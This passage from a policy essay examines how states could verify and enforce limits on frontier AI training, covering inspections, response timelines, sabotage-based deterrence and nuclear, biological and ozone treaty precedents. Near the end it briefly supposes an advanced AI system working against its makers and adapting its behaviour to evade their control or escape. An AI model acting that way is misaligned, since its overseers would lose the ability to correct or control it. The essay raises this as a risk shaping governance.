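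Such proofs cover only declared chips, so inspectors would still have to look for hidden ones. They also take much more computing than the work they describe. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) offers a method that needs less computing, but it is not zero-knowledge because it reveals some information about the model. In June 2026 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, published *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design for states that distrust each other. It relies on repeated calculations and physical monitoring, and would switch to zero-knowledge proofs only "if and when they become viable".

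Some questions are also harder to settle with a proof than the size of a training run. Whether a model is safe to release, for example, may depend on expert judgement or laboratory results. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) points to known limits on how quickly anyone can check a computation that relies on such outside sources, even when privacy does not matter.

*Agentic Witnessing* (2026) puts an AI auditor inside the kind of protected chip area already proposed for confidential evaluations. The auditor examines the private data, answers the inspectors' questions and signs the answers. The answers can still reveal a lot, since 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish a million possibilities. A treaty would therefore have to limit the questions in advance. Both governments would also have to trust the chip and the auditor, and Scher and Thiergart warn that AI models used in this way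 would need to become harder to trick.

A signed answer is also only as reliable as the test behind it. *Attestable Audit* (2026) proposes a way to certify the results of checks on private software. It notes that a formal proof can show that a program meets a stated specification, while testing the program with unusual inputs shows only that it didn't fail during that test.

Filterability therefore looks most achievable for narrow, numerical claims about declared data centres. Daley mentions research that measured and reduced leaks in six limited verification tasks, but he considers it unproven that a whole monitoring system could withstand a hostile state. Even with proof, a government would still have to judge how much remaining risk it should accept.

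### Would China refuse?

These methods are relevant to Chatham House's claim that China cannot accept outside access to model weights. Chatham House quotes no Chinese official and does not explain why China could never agree, so the claim is better read as a judgement about China's interests than as evidence of a settled policy.

The judgement is plausible because inspectors could copy a model and take it with them, which they cannot do with a missile. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes at a common level of precision, which fits on a portable drive. China's proposed export controls of October 2026 also suggest that Beijing considers some AI technology sensitive. American companies and officials would probably object just as strongly to Chinese inspectors copying an unreleased model from OpenAI or Anthropic.

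But Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models, so China does not treat all weights as secret. It has also accepted international inspections of its chemical industry under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which includes protections for trade secrets. China could refuse to hand over weights and still allow chip counts, power measurements or proofs that keep the weights hidden.

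Governments could find out what each would accept by testing such methods together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues consider verification one of the more suitable subjects for joint research between rivals (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025). The United States and the Soviet Union tested verification methods together in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, when scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site.

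## Responding to a violation in time

Even if two governments accept inspections and the inspections detect a violation, somebody still has to establish what happened, choose a response and carry it out before the violator has what it wanted. Daley points out that if inspectors discover a forbidden training run only after the developer has trained and copied the model, the other side learns of the violation too late to prevent it.

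Emery-Xu and colleagues propose five questions for any agreement that depends on verification:

1. How soon would other states discover a violation?
2. How long is the breakout time?
3. Could other states disrupt the programme within those times?
4. Where would each major power stand if the agreement collapsed?
5. How could states get from the present situation to the agreement?

Better inspections mostly help with the first question, but an agreement can do well on that one and still fail on the third.

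### Fifteen days late

Suppose a state starts a forbidden training run that will take 120 days. Inspectors notice it on day 60. The state insists that its chips are doing permitted work, and the parties argue about the evidence for 45 days. The other parties then need 30 days to act. Their response comes on day 135, 15 days after training ends, and by then copies of the model may be in several places.

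| Change | Run ends on day | Response arrives on day | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 135 | No |
| Inspectors notice on day 30 | 120 | 105 | Yes |
| The dispute takes 15 days | 120 | 105 | Yes |
| The response takes 10 days | 120 | 115 | Yes |
| The state has 20% fewer chips | 150 | 135 | Yes |
| The state has twice as many chips | 60 | 135 | No |
| Training methods are three times as efficient | 40 | 135 | No |

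Any one of the first four changes is enough to reverse the result. But if methods became three times as efficient, combining faster detection, a shorter dispute and a quicker response would still bring the response forward only to day 55, too late to stop a 40-day run.

Detection rates can therefore be misleading. If inspectors detected every 120-day run but were equally likely to notice it on any day, a response that took 75 days would arrive in time only when they noticed the run in the first 45 days. Their inspections would help to prevent about 38 per cent of violations.

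Simple rules can shorten the dispute. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a ban on all computation above a certain size would be easier to enforce promptly than a rule that separates acceptable uses from unacceptable ones. But a simple ban also stops harmless work. Another option is to switch the chips off as soon as a serious suspicion arises and argue afterwards. The run would then stop around day 60 however long the argument lasted. But if the suspicion was wrong, 100,000 chips would stand idle for 45 days, which would cost about $216 million at a rent of $2 per chip-hour. A rival might also raise false suspicions to slow the other side down.

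The 120-day deadline is also approximate. A state that stopped training on day 105 would still have saved weights trained with seven-eighths of the planned computation. If training methods improve threefold a year, about six weeks of progress would make up for the missing eighth. Enforcers would therefore have to secure the saved weights as well as stop the run. But if the state's armed forces needed another year to use the model, the breakout time would be much longer than 120 days, and other states could still try to limit the chips that run it.

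### Who would act, and how fast

| Response | Who would carry it out | Effect on a run already under way |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off chip supplies | Countries that make chips and chipmaking equipment | Almost none, since the violator already has its chips |
| Trade sanctions | Governments, perhaps through the UN Security Council | Little within a few months |
| Extra inspections | The agreement's inspectors, if the violator admits them | Better evidence, which could shorten the dispute |
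| Sabotage | Intelligence agencies and military hackers | A delay of uncertain length |
| Force | Armed forces | Could destroy a known site within days, at the risk of war |

An embargo on chips works slowly because it only stops a state from replacing its chips or adding more. If chips wear out evenly over four years, a total embargo that began on the first day of the run would reduce the violator's computing power by about 8 per cent by the last day.

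The responses most likely to stop a training run within 120 days are also the most likely to start a war. Slower penalties can still deter a state from beginning a run, unless it expects to gain a decisive lead that would protect it from the penalties.

### North Korea had years, not days

In 1993, the International Atomic Energy Agency demanded a special inspection in North Korea after intelligence pointed to undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused. In January 2003, it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which it had promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. It tested its first bomb in October 2006, and the Security Council imposed sanctions within a week, in Resolution 1718. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the consequences did not stop the programme, and North Korea carried out five more tests by 2017. The United States also tried cyber sabotage, according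 to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025).

Other states had both the time and the means to stop North Korea. More than 13 years passed between the refused inspection and the first test. American aircraft could have destroyed North Korea's main reactor, but North Korean artillery could have shelled Seoul in return. China, North Korea's largest trading partner, did not want sanctions severe enough to bring down the government. The third of the five questions is therefore about willingness as well as ability, because a longer breakout time helps only if other states are willing to act.

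North Korea is a single, extreme case. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the treaty worked as well as it did because the great powers made it central to their foreign policy, protecting states that complied and threatening those that did not. A small state would also find AI harder to build than a bomb in one respect. North Korea mines its own uranium but cannot make advanced AI chips, so an early enough embargo might keep it from ever starting a large training run. It could still steal a finished model or rent chips abroad under a false name.

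### When the violator is a great power

Most of the pressure that failed against North Korea would be unavailable against the United States or China. Each can veto a Security Council resolution and use nuclear weapons to retaliate against an attack. Sanctions on either would badly hurt the countries that imposed them. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that small states can accept limits on their weapons because a great power may protect them, but no one can offer a great power comparable protection.

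The main remaining penalty for a violation is that the other side stops complying too, so each great power would care a great deal about whether it could respond in time. Suppose the second state reacts as soon as it learns of the violation on day 60, needs 30 days to restart its data centres and then trains for 120 days. It finishes on day 210, 90 days behind the violator. If it had dismantled its data centres and needed a year to rebuild them, it would finish 425 days behind.

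A state would therefore want to keep its chips ready, but ready chips also make cheating faster. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states gave up their existing chips and the industry that makes them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against recommending this because it would sacrifice services that depend on chips, and they think monitoring can work without it.

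Dismantling data centres would also be risky (see the fifth question), because a state that went first would be exposed until its rival followed. The two could reduce that exposure by each shutting down a tenth of their chips at a time and checking that the other had done the same before the next step, so that neither was ever more than a tenth ahead. Scher and colleagues also favour stages, beginning with measures to build confidence and transparency.

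### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a great power would sabotage any AI project that threatened to give a rival overwhelming power, without waiting for an agreement to fail. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends the idea and explains how states could make the stand-off more stable. They would agree on what they found intolerable, allow each other some visibility into their AI projects, and escalate their responses in steps, from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to missile strikes. The clearest trigger would be a large group of AI systems designing their successors without human involvement.

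Unlike nuclear retaliation, MAIM is pre-emptive. A state acts on its own intelligence, so in the timeline above it could skip the 45-day dispute, but it could also attack by mistake. If two states each had a 5 per cent chance each year of wrongly concluding that the other had crossed the line, and attacked each time, the chance of at least one mistaken attack in ten years would be 64 per cent.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, question whether the threat would deter anyone. A state that gives in loses its programme, which is also what it would lose in an attack, so it might as well try. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let *G* be the gain from success, *K* the cost of trying, *s* the chance that sabotage stops the project and *P* any further punishment if it does. The state is better off trying when

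(1 − *s*)*G* > *K* + *sP*.

With *G* = 100 and *K* = 5, sabotage that works nine times in ten deters the state if the further punishment is at least 5.6. If it works only half the time, the punishment must be at least 90, almost as large as the prize.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that sabotage would probably only delay a project, because developers can return to an earlier saved version of a model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. In war games its author had seen, the United States and China sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued more slowly. Threats might therefore have to extend to targets unrelated to AI, which would be much more dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a state determined to race would have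 to spend heavily on protecting its project, and that ignoring smaller attacks would reveal its intentions. Their reply is a good argument that sabotage could slow the race, but a weaker argument that it could prevent it.

Rivals would also have to detect the activity they were trying to deter. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that this is harder than the proposal suggests. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts AI development with a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable. A company could hand over its research to AI gradually, with no obvious moment for a rival to act. MIRI adds that the proposal relies on threats to obtain transparency, although a state needs some transparency before it can make a credible threat.

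Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise line. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks on its power grid would bring a military response, and no one has taken the grid down. But automated research inside a laboratory may not be as obvious as a blackout. The speed of that research also matters. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years, but one of their critics thinks it could be days or weeks. In that case, even a state that had already prepared its sabotage might act too late.

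*Against racing to AGI* warns that if developers protect their projects from hackers and spies, rivals will be left with only the threat of missiles. Delaney concludes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that people who want MAIM to work should therefore prefer remote data centres, where an attack would kill fewer people, and avoid the strongest cybersecurity. Weaker security would also make the models easier for criminals and other states to steal.

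Delaney estimates a roughly 70 per cent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to disempower it. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would attack American AI projects seriously enough to delay them by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is about 25 per cent. These figures are one researcher's judgement, but because every step has to happen, even an 80 per cent chance of each would give only about a 50 per cent chance overall.

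Others would rather make a rival's lead less dangerous. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes preparing the United States to withstand an opponent's AI-enabled military advances, without trying to slow AI down. If armed forces and networks could survive the first year of a rival's lead, the breakout time would be longer and a slow response would be less likely to come too late. This would not help against a system that escaped its developer's control.

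### The draft treaty's deadlines and its veto

MIRI's critique recommends drawing the line earlier, at the chips and data centres that advanced AI requires, where rivals can see a violation sooner. The institute's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, does this. An accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the treaty's Executive Council then calls for a special inspection, the state must open the site within 24 hours. In the earlier example, inspectors could arrive on day 66 if the council decided at once, leaving almost eight weeks to stop the run.

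If the council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up AI chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members may sabotage the project, seize chips or attack data centres. They must explain their action publicly and stop once the threat has gone. They may not use the action to take territory or change a government.

The council begins with two members, the United States and China, and a special inspection needs the consent of both, so either could veto an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this problem because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it. The draft does let a member take protective action on credible evidence, with the council reviewing the action afterwards. The two great powers could act together quickly against a small state, but against each other they would have to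 rely on something like MAIM, although with better evidence and earlier warning. Under the draft, members would promise not to treat a justified attack as a provocation, but a nuclear-armed state might not keep that promise if its data centres were attacked.

The draft also tries to prevent a repeat of North Korea's exit. A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and use that time to hand over its large clusters of AI chips or disable them permanently. It remains subject to attack afterwards if it pursues superintelligence. Twelve months is long enough for three 120-day training runs, so the notice period protects the other states only if the departing state gives up its chips early. A state determined to build superintelligence would probably refuse. But if the treaty set an early deadline, missing it would be an indisputable violation, and the other states would not have to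 spend 45 days arguing about how the chips were being used.

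## How AI compares with earlier international problems

Some violations of international agreements do little harm even when they go on for years. Governments had agreed to stop making CFC-11, a chemical that destroys the ozone layer, by 2010, but in 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that emissions had been rising since about 2012. Later measurements traced much of the rise to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again, probably with little lasting damage. A forbidden AI training run could be finished in four months, which would leave much less time to detect and stop it.

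Some people conclude from contrasts like this that AI is unlike anything governments have dealt with before. That claim is easier to test one feature at a time. The entries in this table are rough judgements, and those for AI are the least certain.

| Problem | Stakes | Margin for error | Gain from defecting | Ease of verification | Substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Destruction of cities or whole countries | Small at first, larger once both sides could retaliate | Very large for the first bombs, small for the thousandth | Tests and missile silos are easy to see, warheads are not | None |
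| Biological weapons | Epidemics that might also strike the attacker | Small for public health, large for the balance of power | Small for a state with nuclear weapons | Hard | Nuclear weapons, for states that have them |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Skin cancer and damage to crops | Large, since harm builds up over decades | Small once substitutes were cheap | Fairly easy, with few producers and traces in the air | Yes, within a few years |
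| Greenhouse gases | Very large, but spread unevenly | Large for any one country or year, though tipping points may exist | Moderate, since others bear most of the damage | Fairly easy for fossil fuels | Few at first, many more now |
| Frontier AI | Great wealth and power, possibly catastrophe | Disputed, possibly very small | Possibly a decisive lead | Fairly easy for large sites, hard for what they compute | Older models for many civilian uses, none for a military lead |

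Every entry in the last row has a close match somewhere above it. Nuclear weapons in 1946, before both sides could retaliate, come closest to matching the whole row.

### A plan to give the atom one owner

In January 1946, only the United States had the atomic bomb. Its secretary of state set up a committee under Dean Acheson to decide how the world might control atomic energy, and the committee sought advice from a group of consultants that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The consultants first considered an agreement in which states would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check that they complied.

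*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* of March 1946 unanimously rejected a system that relied on inspection. Making fuel for a power station and making material for a bomb involve many of the same steps, so inspectors would have to watch lawful plants for signs of misuse. A single uranium enrichment plant of one type would need 300 inspectors. They would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, worked. They would also need to understand the technology as well as the plant's operators did, because they could not look for methods they did not know about. The report's consultants doubted that enough good scientists would want to spend their careers policing other people's work. They also expected suspicion itself to push states to cheat.

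The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant, leaving only safer activities to countries. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that no state would end up with all of them if the arrangement collapsed. Inspectors would have much less to judge, since a secret national enrichment plant would be a violation whatever its purpose. A cap on all large AI training runs would simplify inspection in a similar way.

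The plan relied on "denaturing" nuclear fuel so that nobody could easily use it in a bomb (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). Scientists criticised the idea almost at once, and denaturing never worked as hoped. AI treaties that depend on chips no state can tamper with would carry a similar risk.

### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June 1946. His version would have returned mining and refining to private industry and added swift punishment for violators, which he insisted no country should be able to veto. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban the bomb and destroy existing bombs within three months. In December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Without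 Soviet agreement, the plan had failed by early 1947.

Much of the dispute was about which side would go first. Baruch wanted to start with a survey of Soviet uranium, while the United States kept its bombs until a later stage. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States decided whether to continue with the plan. Gromyko's proposed sequence had the opposite problem, because the United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check on the Soviet Union.

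Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan would probably have failed even with better policymaking. Stalin had committed to building a bomb, and both he and many American officials saw military value in having one. Soviet leaders also regarded foreign inspectors as a threat. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, a Soviet diplomat told an aide to Baruch that his government wanted to pursue its own policies "without any interference or control from the outside".

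American officials did not even have a good idea of their own nuclear strength. One war plan from January 1946 assumed the air force had 196 atomic bombs, when the country had about seven.

All four premises of the argument that cooperation on AI will fail also held for nuclear weapons in 1946. The stakes were enormous, a surprise attack might have been decisive, each side saw an advantage in having the bomb, and inspectors could not easily tell peaceful work from military work. This suggests that a sweeping AI treaty would be hard to negotiate under similar conditions, but it is also evidence against the claim that the conditions are unprecedented. The United States and the Soviet Union later signed several nuclear agreements, so it matters which conditions had changed by then and whether they could change for AI.

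### Seven differences between AI and the bomb

Zaidi and Dafoe name seven ways in which AI differs from early nuclear technology:

- Private companies lead the development of AI, while governments controlled nuclear technology.
- Knowledge of AI is international and widely held, while governments guarded nuclear technology closely.
- AI already has great economic value, and more groups can afford to develop it.
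- Anyone can see why a bomb is dangerous, whereas the risk of an AI accident can seem subtle or fantastic.
- AI accidents are probably harder to prevent, because bombs and reactors are not complex systems that adapt.
- Outsiders can observe nuclear tests and missile deployments more easily, and can control nuclear supplies with less disruption to industry.
- Extra nuclear weapons lose strategic value once a state can retaliate after a surprise attack, whereas AI has no obvious point at which further progress stops being useful.

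Some of these differences have narrowed since 2021. Frontier AI has become more secret because the leading companies now keep their strongest models to themselves. The break-ins of 2026 also made AI accidents easier to imagine, though they were far less destructive than the bombing of Hiroshima.

Zaidi and Dafoe add four differences in historical setting. Two of them make the present less favourable to an agreement on AI. Diplomats in 1946 had just lived through a catastrophic war and had seen what atomic bombs did to cities, and both experiences made radical proposals easier to take seriously. The other two make the present more favourable, because the United States and the Soviet Union had incompatible economic systems and knew less about each other than today's great powers do.

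The nuclear comparison can still be useful despite differences like these. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI. Many of them use the comparison to work out which nuclear policies would fail for AI, and for that purpose the differences are as informative as the similarities. In one of these works, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not accept a proposal that locks in one country's lead.

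### When more weapons stop helping

The last of the seven differences may be the most important for diplomacy. Suppose each of a country's missiles has an independent 10 per cent chance of surviving a surprise attack. With ten missiles, the country has a 65 per cent chance of keeping at least one to retaliate with. With 50, the chance is 99.5 per cent, and another 50 would raise it by only about half a percentage point. A country with 50 missiles can therefore accept a limit without losing much safety, and a rival that cheats by building a few more missiles gains very little.

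Diminishing returns made limits on nuclear weapons possible, but the superpowers built far beyond that point before they agreed on any. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959, but the first agreement to limit long-range missiles came only in 1972. Part of the reason is that each side also wanted to be able to destroy the other's missiles, and extra weapons were still useful for that.

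AI might reach such a point too. Emery-Xu and colleagues imagine a future in which developers have learned to control a certain class of AI systems and would gain only modestly from building anything more powerful. States would then have little reason to take further risks. Something similar could happen in a single area such as hacking, where a slightly better model would be worth little if most important software eventually had few flaws left to exploit.

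But Emery-Xu and colleagues also describe a future in which a more powerful system is always worth some extra danger. Limiting the number of countries in the race would then reduce the risk, but not enough to keep the world safe. Nobody knows which future is more likely. An early levelling-off is harder to count on if AI helps to design its successors, since a small lead could then become a larger one.

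### Inspectors at the missile factory

The 1972 missile agreement, part of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), froze the number of launchers, which satellites could count. It did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, so both sides added more. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, presents the SALT agreements as evidence that even bitter rivals can cooperate, while acknowledging that they did not fully succeed in reducing arsenals. The agreements also show the risk of limiting the wrong thing, and Kaplan raised a similar objection to limits on pretraining.

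Later treaties included on-site inspections. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants for 13 years. The START treaty of 1991 extended inspections to long-range missiles. New START, signed in 2010, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year.

These treaties are evidence against a broader claim by Emery-Xu and colleagues that great powers have not accepted monitoring as invasive as what smaller states accept from the International Atomic Energy Agency. Under them, American and Soviet officers went inside each other's missile bases. But the treaties limited weapons that both sides already understood and had in large numbers. They did not restrict most research, and the INF Treaty allowed similar missiles on ships and aircraft.

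Earlier arms control agreements also had a wide margin for error. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the INF Treaty in 2014 and did not leave until 2019. It could wait that long because one new type of missile did not threaten its ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack. A state that suspected a rival of training a decisive AI system might think even a few weeks was too long to wait.

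### A ban that nobody could check

States agreed to ban biological weapons without providing for inspections, and the Soviet Union violated the ban on a huge scale. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Soviet Union was starting a massive expansion of its programme when it signed the convention in 1972. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014) reports between 40 and 50 research, development and production facilities, plus a large military testing site. They belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health and to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. In his insider's account, *Biohazard*, Alibek describes Biopreparat as the hub of a "clandestine empire".

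Western governments were suspicious, especially after an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people in 1979, which the Soviet government blamed on contaminated meat. Much of the detail came out only after senior scientists began defecting in 1989. By then the programme had operated at dozens of sites for well over a decade while outsiders struggled to prove what it was doing.

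Biological weapons programmes are the strongest historical evidence for pessimism about verification, because inspectors have to judge what a laboratory is for, and a weapons laboratory can pass for a vaccine plant. They are an imperfect guide to a cap on training runs, which inspectors could check without judging what a model was for. The comparison is more worrying for small, specialised models that could help someone make a weapon, because these could be as easy to hide as a biological programme.

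The gain from cheating also differed. The Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear weapons, so its secret programme did little to change the balance of power. A state that will cheat on that scale for a modest military gain might be even more tempted by a decisive one.

Governments later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly to protect its defensive research and its companies' secrets. Biological science has kept advancing since then and, like AI, it can outpace a treaty. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) argues that the convention's future depends on whether the world can match the pace of biological innovation.

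### Substitutes and trade in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful of these cases. Companies had used chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Governments first agreed to halve the use of CFCs and later to end it, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The world has since phased out almost all of the chemicals the treaty controls.

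Countries had unusually good incentives to cooperate on the Montreal Protocol. In the 1980s, the US government estimated that the protocol's cuts to ozone-depleting chemicals would cost the country about $21 billion. It expected benefits of more than $1.3 trillion, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths, even if no other country acted. The US therefore did not face a prisoner's dilemma. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes, so people could keep using refrigerators.

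Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave reluctant countries a reason to join. Suppose that joining costs a country 3 units, and that staying out costs it 10 units if all its trading partners are members, 5 if half are, and so on. Staying out is then the better choice only while fewer than 30 per cent of its partners have joined. Above that point, the remaining countries have a reason to join too. Richer members also paid for poorer ones to switch to substitutes.

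Climate agreements have lacked most of these advantages. When negotiations began, fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, the substitutes were expensive, and each country received only a small share of the benefit from its own cuts. Cheaper solar panels and batteries have since made the problem more like phasing out CFCs, although reducing emissions still requires much larger changes to the economy.

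Parts of the ozone approach could work for AI. Countries in an agreement could refuse to sell advanced chips to those outside it, which would put strong pressure on states that rely on imports. This would be much less effective against the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips, and, like the current export controls, it would weaken as China's own industry improved. Substitutes are harder to find for AI. Older AI models can serve many civilian users, as noted in the reply to Koonin, but they can't give a government a lead over a rival that has the same models.

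### Has a major power ever accepted such a limit?

Emery-Xu and colleagues looked for precedents and found no clear case of major powers agreeing to verified limits on developing a powerful military technology that had no military substitute. A treaty does not count as a precedent if it binds only smaller states, if nobody can verify it, if it limits a weapon's deployment but not its development, or if other weapons could do the same job.

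One list covers 42 agreements, from an 1868 declaration against small exploding bullets to the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. According to the list, 20 had no provision for verification and ten relied on each state's own satellites and other intelligence. The remaining 12 had some form of inspection, at least on paper, but most apply mainly to states without nuclear weapons or lack full support from the major powers.

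The list understates how much inspection major powers have accepted. It records only national intelligence for START and New START, but both treaties also allowed on-site inspections. The finding still holds, because those treaties limited existing kinds of weapons. However, several other agreements are closer to counterexamples.

**The Washington Naval Treaty (1922).** The leading navies capped their number of battleships, then among the most powerful weapons. They also restricted quality by limiting each new battleship to 35,000 tons. They did this without inspectors. However, the navies put more money into substitutes, including cruisers, aircraft carriers and submarines, and Japan left the system in 1936.

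Emery-Xu and colleagues treat the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a limit on deployment, but its text also banned developing and testing missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Their stronger argument is that such defences would not have changed the strategic balance at the time.

**The Chemical Weapons Convention (1993).** The United States, Russia and China all accepted a ban on developing chemical weapons and agreed to intrusive inspections. By 2023, members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles. But poison gas added little to the military power of countries that had modern air forces and nuclear weapons.

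The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (1996) is perhaps the closest case to AI, because a state that cannot test finds it much harder to develop new kinds of nuclear weapon. The treaty also has a worldwide network of sensors to detect tests. But unlike the narrower test ban of 1963, it has never entered into force. The United States and China signed but did not ratify it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The major powers also already had reliable weapon designs and could use computers to maintain them.

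The finding holds across these cases only if all its conditions are included. The condition about substitutes is easy to misapply. After states give up a weapon, it is easy to conclude that they never needed it, and then no agreement could count as a counterexample. Evidence from the time avoids this problem. The dismissive British view of biological weapons, mentioned earlier, dates from before the ban, so that case is sound, but the other cases need similar evidence.

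### What a missing precedent proves

The lack of a precedent among the 42 agreements is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them were attempts to do something else. The clearest attempts at such a limit are the plans of 1946 and the proposals that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev exchanged at Reykjavik in 1986, and both failed. If every attempt has the same chance of success, two failures are compatible with any chance up to about 78 per cent, because a higher one would produce two failures in a row less than one time in 20. If all 42 agreements had been failed attempts, the chance would probably be below about 7 per cent by the same standard.

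Two cases therefore cannot establish that a limit on AI is impossible. Zaidi and Dafoe similarly warn that the early nuclear negotiations are a single case, and that one large shock might have changed the outcome. They recommend studying how people made decisions instead of relying on the outcome.

The small number of attempts is still informative, since governments may have made so few because they expected to fail or did not want to succeed. A plausible explanation for the pattern among the successes is that a state loses little from a rival's cheating if it has a good substitute for the weapon it gave up, but may lose a great deal if it has none. The lack of a precedent is therefore a reason to expect a frontier AI limit to be difficult and to look for ways to make cheating less advantageous. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that unprecedented technology might produce unprecedented political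 structures, though nobody should assume that it will.

### Where AI is easier

AI has some advantages over the earlier cases. Only a few companies can train frontier models, and they depend on chips that even fewer companies can make. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this infrastructure may be easier to regulate than nuclear weapons infrastructure. They also point out that companies cannot ignore the law as freely as states ignore treaties. Even governments that are behind in technology have fined Google billions of dollars. This advantage would shrink if governments took over frontier development.

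The history of nuclear weapons suggests that a bottleneck may not last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, wrongly believed that the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and would need a revolution in extraction methods to use what it had. The science advisers Vannevar Bush and James Conant had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union, helped by spies, first tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Hatz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord concluded from this history that even security as tight as Los Alamos's would not keep key AI ideas from leaking to rivals.

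Chips are also a weaker bottleneck than uranium in two respects, according to work by Sastry and colleagues that Hatz summarises. Chips emit no radiation for detectors to find, and someone who steals a model's weights can skip the training that requires chips. Baker is more hopeful about verification in a 2023 study that Hatz also describes, arguing that inspectors could make the problem no harder than ones they have handled before if they focus on hardware and develop their methods early.

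Fear of losing control could also make cooperation easier on AI than it was on nuclear weapons. A nuclear bomb stays where its owner puts it, so owning one can make a country feel safer. A government that believed its own AI might escape would have a reason to hold back even if it expected to win the race. Biological weapons are a partial precedent, since armies disliked them partly because the weapons could harm their own side. But the Soviet Union built them anyway, so a danger to the owner does not guarantee restraint. Governments would also have to share the fear for it to help them cooperate.

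### New features and new combinations

Most of what makes AI hard to govern also appeared in earlier international problems. Enrichment plants had both peaceful and military uses in 1946. Biological laboratories were easy to disguise, private companies made CFCs, and climate policy has long had to compete with economic growth. Even the ability to copy a dangerous product has a precedent, because a few microbes can grow into a large supply. Model weights are easier to copy and send than microbes, but the difference is one of degree.

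Two features of advanced AI have no close precedent. First, AI can help to develop its own successors, which a bomb cannot do. This could widen a lead and leave less time to respond. Second, an advanced AI system might work against its makers' wishes and adapt its behaviour to avoid their control, unlike a pathogen, which can escape from a laboratory but cannot plan to do so. This possibility makes the race more dangerous for everyone in it, including the winner, and so could push governments towards an agreement.

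Henry Kissinger and his co-authors claim that no technology before AI was at once dual-use, easy to spread and potentially very destructive. Emery-Xu and colleagues reply that some biotechnology fits this description, but agree that these properties have rarely, if ever, come together. Biotechnology would also give less of a general military advantage than AI might.

The successful agreements each had something that made up for their weak points. The ozone treaty had cheap substitutes for the banned chemicals and time to correct mistakes. Missile treaties limited weapons that satellites could count, and each additional missile was worth less. The biological weapons ban had no inspections, but it also had little effect on the balance between the major powers. A limit on frontier AI might have no substitutes, little time to correct mistakes and no diminishing returns, so it would have to rely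 more on detecting large training runs early and on each side's fear of what its own systems might do.

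## What governments have agreed, and which agreements ask for less

No international agreement yet limits the training of frontier AI, so governments have not faced the four obstacles in their hardest form. But they have made other promises about AI since 2023, and these offer some evidence about which obstacles matter.

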